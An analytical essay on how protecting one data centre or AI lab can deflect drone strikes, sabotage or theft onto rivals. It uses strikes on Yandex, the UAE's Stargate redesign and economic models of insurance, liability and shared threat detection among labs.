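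Spare capacity protects a company well against one attack but may invite further attacks on it, and this may have given Ukraine a reason to keep hitting Yandex. Yandex regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five, so one strike would have achieved fairly little. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode, and an analyst quoted by Meduza said that it had run out of spare capacity. Because each strike made the next one more damaging, an attacker would gain more from continuing to hit Yandex than from spreading his drones over several companies.

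The evidence that Sberbank had protected its sites better than Yandex is poor. Some Russian commentators thought it had, because its services kept running after the strike on Balakovo. But the Council on Foreign Relations describes the Balakovo site as still under construction, and the supercomputer planned for it was not due to start work until 2027, so there may have been little to disrupt. If the commentators were right, Ukraine attacked a better-protected company within a week of attacking a less protected one, which would be unexpected if it preferred easy targets.

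Ukraine does not seem to have struck data centres instead of military targets. On the day of the Kaluga strike, its general staff also announced strikes on two missile-related facilities and a plant that makes missile fuel components, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). If Ukraine had enough drones for all of them, it was like the ransomware gang that could deal with any number of victims, and protecting one site would have diverted few drones to the others.

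Russian owners have conflicting incentives to protect their facilities. Under a decree that Vladimir Putin issued in August, the state can take over the administration of poorly protected facilities, which gives owners a strong reason to harden them. But on 11 October Yandex changed its user agreement to treat drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it is not liable. Its customers now bear more of the loss from an attack, so Yandex has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

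### How are the Emirates redesigning their campus?

The UAE had planned to put 5 gigawatts of AI computing on a single 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026, sources told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and north-east. The new design includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. It will probably also include blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

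The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, stays where it is with some added protection. Reuters could not find out what the changes would cost, but each 1 percent that protection adds to the phase's $30 billion cost would be $300 million. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review.

Splitting the UAE's campus into smaller sites could change which country an attacker prefers, even if no site becomes harder to hit. Suppose an attacker can destroy one site and wants only to destroy as many gigawatts as possible. The UAE has one campus of 5 gigawatts, and a neighbouring country has one of 1 gigawatt. If his chance of success is the same at both, he attacks the UAE. If the UAE splits its campus into ten sites of half a gigawatt each, the neighbour becomes the better target. The expected damage falls by four-fifths,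 which criminologists would call benign displacement, but the neighbour now bears all the remaining damage.

An attacker who wants a symbolic target may not care how large the site is. An attack on any of the ten sites would make the news, so he can pick the one with the weakest defences. In that case, splitting the campus limits the damage he does but does little to divert him to another country.

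Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, whose air defences may also protect the data centre. But the base is also a target, and a drone that misses it, or debris from one shot down on the way, could hit the data centre.

Some owners hope to avoid attack by keeping sites secret. After losing three data centres, Yandex opened what Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* calls "secret availability zones". Unlike Shavell's hidden safe, a secret site can deflect attacks, because an attacker who doesn't know it exists sends his drones to the sites he does know about. The secrecy may not last long. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map of Stargate UAE, whose location was not public at the time.

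### Where have customers and new projects gone?

There is clearer evidence that customers have moved than that attacks have. Amazon told its Gulf customers to move their data to other regions, and said in September that most had resumed operations elsewhere. Yandex advised its customers to arrange backup capacity with three Russian competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* that Russian companies also looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) also describes a move to foreign clouds.

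Attacks may follow customers who move to another data centre, though the move itself is not deflection. The more businesses depend on a data centre, the more an attacker can disrupt by hitting it, so a rival that takes in Yandex's customers becomes a more valuable target. About a week after Yandex recommended VK Cloud, Ukraine struck the data centre serving VKontakte, which belongs to the same group as VK Cloud. Nothing suggests that the recommendation influenced the strike.

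Moving data abroad can protect it without putting the new host at much risk. Ukraine has stored critical data in allied European countries, which has limited the damage from Russian strikes. To reach that data with drones, Russia would have to attack those countries and start a war with them, whereas a burglar who finds one house barred can try the next without any such consequence. Russian companies can't easily protect their data this way, because Russia requires them to keep it in the country.

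Backups also reduce the data lost in an attack. Yandex could not restore 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data because its equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The company has since made backups the default. Backups mostly limit losses, but they may also deflect attacks if attackers learn that a strike will cause no outage and look for a company without backups. Datagroup, for instance, kept its services running in Kyiv, while the strike on Cosmonova took television channels off the air.

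The evidence on new building is mixed. In March, Meta paused work on an undersea cable that was to run through the Gulf. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the Emirati campus and eventually to take a fifth of its capacity, but by September it had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled. *The Wall Street Journal* reported this in an article that BenLurkin (2026) reposted in part as *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*. OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making good progress in the UAE. Neither company seems to have moved its project to another country. Soliman expects the Gulf's AI plans to go ahead because the reasons for them have not changed.

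Insurance may influence where companies build next. The Council on Foreign Relations says that insuring data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive, but not by how much. As a rough illustration, suppose a $30 billion site has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a year. An insurer would have to charge at least $300 million a year to cover it. If the chance were only 0.1 percent in another country, building there would save $270 million a year. If that country were out of Iran's reach, the move would reduce the total risk without deflecting any attacks.

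Insurance premiums would not correct for deflection between neighbouring countries. If the UAE's new defences pushed Iranian drones towards Bahrain, insurance would become cheaper in the UAE and more expensive in Bahrain, but builders in the UAE would not pay any of Bahrain's increase.

### Does one country's air defence leave another exposed?

A country can also put others at risk by using up air defences they need, even if no attacker changes targets. In the autumn of 2026, Russia stepped up its missile and drone attacks on Ukraine, taking advantage of a shortage of interceptors for Patriot, an American air-defence system. The Associated Press attributes the shortage to the war with Iran, which had drained stocks.

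Suppose two countries have different enemies, each of which fires 60 missiles a year. Every missile that lands does the same damage. Each interceptor stops one missile, and the manufacturer can make only 60 interceptors a year. If the countries share them equally, 30 missiles land in each. If the richer country gets 50, only 10 missiles land there, but 50 land in the other. In both cases, 60 missiles land in total. The result is the same as if the richer country had deflected 20 missiles to the other, although neither enemy has ever considered attacking the other enemy's target.

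If the countries bid against each other, they could lose everything they gain from the interceptors. Each would pay up to 10 to stop one more missile, and there are only half as many interceptors as missiles, so the price would rise to about 10. They would spend 600 to prevent 600 of damage. The manufacturer might use the money to expand production, which could better protect both countries in later years. In reality, the United States has a large say in who receives Patriots, so a country's influence in Washington may matter as much as what it can pay.

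It is uncertain whether the shortage led to the loss of any data centres in Ukraine. Patriots are mainly for stopping missiles, and Russia said it used Geran drones against Omega Telecom and Kyivstar. Cheaper weapons can shoot down these drones. The shortage is better evidence that one war can weaken defences in another than that data centres in particular became more exposed.

Russia also has too little air defence to cover its large territory, according to Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group. In October its digital ministry was in talks with the military about protecting data centres. Any systems the data centres get may have to come from refineries or power stations, which Ukraine also attacks. The Russian government is responsible for all of these sites and can weigh their needs against each other, whereas no government has to weigh the UAE's needs against Ukraine's.

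The Emirati redesign could increase competition for air defences. Defences that cover one campus may not cover ten sites spread across the country, so the UAE may need more of them after splitting up the project. Jammers are reusable, and concrete and tunnels don't reduce the supply of interceptors available to others, but all three could still make a neighbour's unprotected data centre look like the easier target.

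## What would a joint defence do differently, and how could rivals get there?

A government responsible for every AI lab in a country gains nothing by pushing a saboteur from one lab to another of equal value. Economists use the term "planner" for a decision-maker who counts everyone's losses and spending. A planner's choices show what rivals could achieve by acting together.

### How a planner spreads protection

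Suppose a planner has 60 units of protection to divide among three labs. An attack would do 100 units of damage at lab A, 60 at B and 20 at C, and each unit of protection reduces the damage at one lab by 1. The attacker sees how the labs are protected and makes one attack, where it will do the most damage.

| How the planner spends 60 | Damage at A | Damage at B | Damage at C | He attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
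| **20 on each lab** | 80 | 40 | 0 | A |
| **All of it on A** | 40 | 60 | 20 | B |
| **50 on A, 10 on B** | 50 | 50 | 20 | A or B |

The last plan is the best. Moving one unit from A to B would raise the damage at A to 51, and the attacker would go there. Lab C gets nothing because the attacker would ignore it even without protection. The planner starts to protect C only when he has more than 120 to spend, because it takes 120 to bring A and B down to C's level.

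Powell (2007), *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, gives a general method for finding the best allocation against an attacker who chooses his target. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, prove that when the attacker cannot see the protection before choosing, the defender reduces the damage at every site he protects to the same level and spends nothing on sites that start below it. In Powell (2009), *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"*, the attacker can see the protection first, and the defender makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two value the sites differently. When several sites are equally attractive, the attacker strikes the one whose loss hurts the defender least, probably because the defender could otherwise add a little protection to the chosen site and shift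 the attack to one whose loss would hurt less.

A planner who faces floods instead of saboteurs can concentrate his money, because protecting one site doesn't send the flood to another. Golany and colleagues show that with one kind of protection, he can fully protect the most worthwhile sites and leave the rest unprotected, except for at most one that he protects partly.

### Targets that are too secure

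Planners often don't know what an attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) finds that a defender in this position sometimes prefers a site to be more vulnerable, even if making it safer would cost nothing.

Suppose, for example, that a successful attack would cause the planner a loss of 100 at lab A and 20 at lab B, and that each attack has a 0.5 chance of success. The planner thinks the attacker is equally likely to choose either lab, so the expected loss is 30. The planner is then offered free protection that would cut the chance of success at B to 0.1. If this made the attacker choose A nine times out of ten, the expected loss would rise to about 45, so the planner should refuse the offer, although B's owner, deciding alone, would accept it.

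Bier (2005), in an earlier summary with the same title, applies this to American spending on domestic security. Congress guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of one large grant programme, regardless of the state's risk, and Wyoming received more per person than New York. *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) reports that the states shared more than a third of the money equally. Bier points out that protecting unlikely targets can do harm as well as waste money, because it may push attackers towards places where they would kill more people. Occasional small attacks could therefore be a sign that a defence is working.

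A government with central control may still not behave like a planner. Bier notes that an aviation agency may count only the risks to aviation and ignore attacks that it deflects to trains. Russia's digital ministry could make the same mistake if it won air defences for data centres and left refineries with fewer.

What a planner protects also depends on the number of targets. If a country has thousands of similar sites and expects one attack, the chance that any one site is hit is tiny, so a planner protects none of them. Protecting a few targets that stand out can still be useful. On this reasoning, a government might guard a handful of leading AI labs but not every start-up that trains a model.

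### When deflection does good

The planner leaves some targets open so that attacks will do less damage. Mikos argues that people protecting only themselves often produce a similar result. Someone buys a precaution when

C < (p − pₚ) × H

where C is its cost, p is the general risk of the crime, pₚ is the lower risk with the precaution and H is the harm that the crime would do to that person. Those with the most to lose are the most likely to buy, so crime tends to move to people whom it hurts less. Mikos calls the people with unusually large losses "eggshell" victims. A man may be deeply attached to his wedding ring, but a thief gets no more for it than for any other ring, so society gains if the thief steals a different one.

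In a simple example, an attacker is certain to strike one of two AI projects and doesn't care which. The leader would lose 100 if hit, and the small project would lose 20. If only one project has a visible protective measure, he attacks the other. If both or neither have it, he picks at random. Buying the measure cuts the leader's expected loss by 50 and the small project's by 10, whether or not the other project buys it.

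| Price of the measure | Who buys it | Joint cost | Lowest possible joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | Both | 76 | 28, if only the leader buys |
| **30** | Only the leader | 50 | 50, if only the leader buys |
| **45** | Only the leader | 65 | 60, if nobody buys |

Without any protection, the joint cost would be 60. At a price of 30, Mikos is right, because deflection saves more than it costs. At a price of 45, the leader still buys the measure, but it costs more than the 40 it saves the two projects combined. The worst result comes at the lowest price, because the small project can then afford to push the attacker back towards the leader. Mikos lists wealth constraints, distorted information and "domino effects" as reasons why displacement may not do good.

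Unlike someone stealing a ring, a saboteur wants to cause damage. If he gains as much as his victim loses, deflecting him from the leader to the small project also gives him less reason to attack at all, which strengthens Mikos's argument.

This improvement leaves the small project worse off. At a price of 30, the leader's total cost falls from 50 to 30, while the small project's rises from 10 to 20. The leader could pay the small project 10 in compensation and still be 10 better off, but nothing obliges it to.

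A small project can also have more to lose than the leader but be unable to afford protection. Suppose an attack would destroy the small project's only model and cost it 100, whereas the leader has backups and would lose 40. The protective measure costs 15, which the small project cannot raise. The leader buys it because doing so saves 20. This deflects the attack to the small project and raises the joint cost from 70 to 115. The joint cost would be lowest, at 55, if only the small project had the measure. A grant would let the small project buy it, but the leader would buy it as well, for a joint cost of 100.

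A project's own losses also don't include the harm a stolen model could do to the public. A start-up might lose little if someone copied its weights, because it would still have them, but a planner would protect the model anyway if it could help somebody build a weapon.

### Minimum standards

A common security standard is perhaps the simplest rule for rivals to adopt, but a minimum cannot stop them from trying to outspend one another. In the ten-target example with one certain attack, each target already spends 9, so a minimum of 5 would change nothing and a minimum of 12 would raise the joint cost from 190 to 220. A maximum would help more, and a limit of 1 per target would lower the joint cost to 110.

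A spending minimum helps when targets spend too little. In the version of the example where a 1 percent rise in every target's spending cuts attacks by 2 percent, a minimum of 11.7 would lower the joint cost from 184 to 176.

Applying the same rule to unequal targets can undo useful deflection. If a standard forced both the leader and the small project to buy the measure at 30, the attacker would again choose between them at random, and the joint cost would rise from 50 to 120. The best rule may also vary by place. Requiring guards may help Italian banks in dense urban markets, but society could gain from restricting guards in sparse rural ones, according to Maheshri and Mastrobuoni's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When defense is not a public good* (2020).

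A standard for AI labs could therefore depend on how much damage an attack would do to everybody. A small lab with a dangerous model would have to guard its weights as carefully as a large lab does, but a lab whose model is no better than one that is freely available would not have to.

Labs could hardly agree to cap security against theft, because the public would bear much of the risk. Competitors that jointly limited their spending might also face antitrust scrutiny. Host countries would find it difficult to cap air defences around data centres, since these may also protect people who live nearby. Host countries could instead require data centres to keep copies of customers' data in another region, which would reduce the damage from an attack without much affecting which country the attacker chooses.

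### Insurance that discourages protection

Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that governments have a reason to subsidise terrorism insurance when protection deflects attacks, because some of the carelessness that insurance encourages is then useful. Governments usually worry about this carelessness.

Subsidising insurance can end the race to buy protection, as the example of the two houses and the burglar shows. The burglar makes one break-in a year, which costs the victim $1,000, and bars cost $300. Suppose both owners are fully insured, at premiums equal to their expected losses. Bars lower an owner's premium by $500 whether or not her neighbour has them, so both owners buy bars. If the government pays half of every premium, bars save an owner only $250, which is less than their price, so neither buys them. Each then pays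 $250 for insurance and $250 in tax to fund the subsidy. Their joint cost is $1,000, compared with $1,600 when both buy bars.

A tax on bars would be more direct, but Lakdawalla and Zanjani doubt that a government could identify and tax every form of protection against terrorists. Firms can move offices or avoid public places, and some precautions have other uses. A dog that sniffs out bombs may also find drugs, and background checks on employees can catch ordinary thieves.

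In their model, at least a small insurance subsidy is always worthwhile when protection harms other targets. In an insurance market that works well, a small subsidy reduces excess protection at almost no cost. Larger subsidies are costly because they lead people to buy more insurance than it is worth.

The subsidy works only if people who buy more insurance protect themselves less. It may also fail against an attacker who always strikes the weakest target, because people keep undercutting one another unless the subsidy leads them all to insure fully, as the two owners do.

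Cheap theft insurance for AI labs could be dangerous. A lab would have less reason to guard its model weights, and its insurer would compensate the lab but not the people whom a stolen model might harm. A subsidy only for insurance against physical damage to buildings and equipment would avoid most of this problem.

A host country has little reason to offer such a subsidy for its neighbours' sake. If the UAE subsidised insurance for its data centres and their owners bought less protection, Bahrain might suffer fewer attacks, but Emirati taxpayers would pay. The UAE might still offer the subsidy for its own benefit. Lakdawalla and Zanjani point out that cautious behaviour can damage national prestige if people see it as giving in to terrorists. If Iran wanted to create doubts about building in the UAE, as Soliman thinks, then keeping companies there has some value to the country beyond their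 rent.

Insurance may reduce excess protection even without a subsidy. Bier observes that an insurer covers many buildings and so bears a larger share of the total losses than any one owner. An insurer that covered several rival labs would save little from a measure that sent the saboteur from one of them to another, so it would offer little or no discount for it.

### Lawsuits and pools

Courts could make targets pay for the attacks they deflect. If the first of the two homeowners owed her neighbour the extra $500 a year that her bars cost him, the bars would no longer be worth buying.

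*Optimal Liability for Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Talley, 2005) works out which lawsuits would lead everyone to take the right precautions when courts cannot reach the terrorists. The owner of a damaged building could sue the owner of an undamaged one for protecting it too well, but owners of undamaged buildings might also have claims against the owner of the damaged one. The damaged building's owner might also recover money from injured bystanders, because crowds attract terrorists. The payments would often differ from the harm, and some would go to people who had suffered none.

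Bystanders already have a plausible claim against a building owner who took too few precautions, and the owner of a damaged building might have one against a neighbour who took too many. Lakdawalla and Talley think the other lawsuits would fit American law badly.

Even the claim for excessive precautions would be hard for an AI lab to win, because the lab would have to show that the saboteur would have attacked its rival if the rival's security had been weaker. Both labs would probably have to reveal details of their security in court, which would help the next attacker.

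Customers of a data centre resemble the bystanders. When Yandex's customers moved to another company, they made that company's data centres more attractive targets. A fully consistent system would charge them for this, though a customer that has just lost its servers is unlikely to be sued.

Because such a system would be so impractical, Lakdawalla and Talley prefer a compulsory public insurance pool that potential targets fund together and that compensates victims directly. Like Lee's risk-sharing contract, a pool makes its members care less about which of them the attacker chooses, but it may also need to reward members that stop an attack.

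A government could require all the large labs in its country to join a pool, but foreign labs would remain outside, and members would still gain by deflecting attacks to them. Nobody can force host countries themselves to join a pool, and the country that expects the fewest attacks would have the best reason to stay out, since it would mostly be paying for damage elsewhere.

### Keeping security secret

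The LoJack studies suggest that hidden protection does not deflect attacks from one target to another, so rivals could agree to keep quiet about their defences. Each would be tempted to break the agreement, because a lab with a reputation for strong security attracts customers and sends attackers elsewhere.

A planner, by contrast, usually prefers to announce his defences. Bier explains that a single defender generally does better this way, because he can steer the attacker to places where an attack would do less damage. Rivals also use visible defences to steer the attacker, but towards one another.

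But planners sometimes benefit from secrecy as well. The United States cannot put an air marshal on every flight, and if terrorists knew which flights had one, they would choose a flight without one. And if only one of a lab's buildings has armed guards, a thief may conclude that the weights are inside, just as a camera outside a house suggests valuables.

Decoys exploit the thief's ignorance. Computer security teams set up "honey pots", machines that seem to hold valuable information but don't. If several labs kept worthless weights that looked real, a thief who didn't know which labs had them would expect to gain less from stealing from any lab, so labs without decoys would benefit too.

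Labs could also show their security ratings to a regulator or an insurer without publishing them. This would keep some outside pressure on labs to fix weaknesses and make it harder for attackers to compare them. Host countries have fewer options, because blast walls and missile batteries are hard to hide.

### Weakening the attacker

Protection of one lab may send an attacker to another, but arresting him protects them both. In Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, a terrorist group's recruits, money, weapons, knowledge and supporters form a stock of capacity, S. Left alone, the stock grows at an average rate μ. If a government slows this growth by q, then over a short time dt the stock grows on average by

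(μ − q)dt

Expected damage rises faster than a group's capacity. If it rose with the square of capacity, for example, a group that doubled its capacity would be expected to do four times as much damage.

The government can slow the growth of the group's stock of weapons, money and recruits by seizing weapons, blocking money or discouraging recruits. The first steps are cheap, but stopping the last shipment or the most committed recruit is very expensive, so the government should keep up a constant, moderate effort. It can also destroy the stock directly, for instance by invading the area where the group has its camps. Most of the expense of such an operation comes at the start. Keohane and Zeckhauser suggest that a dozen bombing runs may cost half as much as several hundred. The best policy therefore combines constant pressure with occasional large operations.

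Hausken and Zhuang (2011) find that when a terrorist has few resources, a government does best to attack those resources until he is deterred, and to spend nothing on defence. Attacking the attacker's resources would be especially useful when there are too many targets to guard. If police broke up an extortion gang, small AI projects that cannot afford much security would benefit as much as the leading projects.

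Governments that hack or sabotage labs are harder to weaken. Keohane and Zeckhauser argue that the threat of massive retaliation doesn't contain terrorists, who are hard to find and own little they would mind losing. A state has more to lose, so threats may work better against it. But destroying its drones or arresting its hackers could start a war or worsen an existing one. Each country threatened by the same attacker also has a reason to let another take that risk.

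Protecting a place can also put more people at risk there. According to Bier, work by Keohane and Zeckhauser shows that when a government makes a city safer, more people may move in, which makes the city more attractive to terrorists. In their extreme case, everyone ends up facing the same risk as before. The same could happen with data centres. If better defences halved the chance that each site in the Gulf would be destroyed, and companies responded by building twice as many sites of the same size, the expected damage would be unchanged.

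### Sharing what each target detects

Rivals can also help one another to recognise attacks. Bono models one organisation with N attack surfaces, meaning separate ways in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. The organisation has a fixed capacity to analyse warnings, which it divides equally among them. The fraction γ measures how far a warning on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others. Before either side invests in AI, the ratio between the effect of the attacker's first unit of investment and that of the defender's is

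R = r × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where r is the ratio when there is only one surface. When R is below 1, a unit of investment does more for the defender than for the attacker.

Suppose r is 0.5 and there are ten surfaces. If warnings on one surface reveal nothing about the others, γ is 0 and R is 5, so the attacker has a large advantage. If γ is 0.5, R falls to about 0.9. If every warning is fully useful on every surface, R is 0.5, the same as with a single surface.

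Bono proves this for a single organisation. The same logic may extend to many companies, which would then spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection, but this is a conjecture without a formal derivation. A hacker may try the same trick on several companies, and none of them can see the whole campaign from its own records. They would all benefit from pooling their warnings, but each company counts only its own share of that benefit.

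A lab can have too little incentive to share a warning that would help the whole group. Suppose a useful warning costs a lab 3 to prepare and saves each of ten labs 1, including the lab that prepared it. The warning is worth 10 to the group but only 1 to that lab, so the lab doesn't share it. Rivalry further discourages sharing, because if the warning makes the other labs harder to attack, a hacker who needs only one victim may attack the lab that sent it instead.

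Not all information helps the group. As Sandler and Lapan showed for countries, targets that learn whom an attacker prefers may use that knowledge to divert him to one another. A warning about the attacker's methods is safer to share, because it helps to stop him whichever target he chooses.

Shared detection has limits that matter for AI labs. Bono expects that a state determined to break into a valuable target will switch to simpler methods, which leave fewer traces, rather than give up. Sharing also cannot stop the first break-in at a common supplier. It can only help the supplier's customers notice what the attacker does next.

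### What the labs share

AI labs have begun to share warnings despite their rivalry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities and threats, including details of suspected attackers and their methods, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged all three kinds of information and used it to make their models and systems safer. It gave no figures for how much they had shared or how many attacks this had stopped.

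In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copiers use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. If only one lab blocked them, they could collect answers from another. They may already be collecting from all three, in which case a block at one lab would shift little copying to the others. A shared list of suspicious accounts would still help every lab.

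Antitrust law does not seem to have prevented this cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property. Warnings about hackers are also easier to justify than an agreement between competitors on how much to spend. But the law may still discourage some sharing. In April 2026 the American think tank FDD (2026) wrote that further sharing would need more explicit government oversight, and in May the Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to enable and encourage it.

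Governments take part mostly by invitation. The Forum describes voluntary briefings in which a lab might tell an agency about a new threat or the early results of its tests. It also recommends learning from the cybersecurity industry, where companies have more experience sharing information about attackers.

The Forum also develops best practices for the industry. It has used shared information to prepare guidance on handling prompts that could help someone carry out a cyber or biological attack. That guidance covers misuse by customers, so it does not set a common level of protection against thieves and saboteurs.

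Host countries would give up less by sharing warnings than by sharing missiles. A Gulf state whose radar picks up a drone on its way to a neighbour can pass on the warning and keep all its interceptors. It may hesitate if the warning reveals what its radar can detect, or if it fears that the attacker will treat its help as taking sides.

Only a few AI companies share such information so far. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. Small projects would probably have to wait longer. Until then, criminals can still use methods that the large labs have learned to recognise against start-ups that have had no warning.
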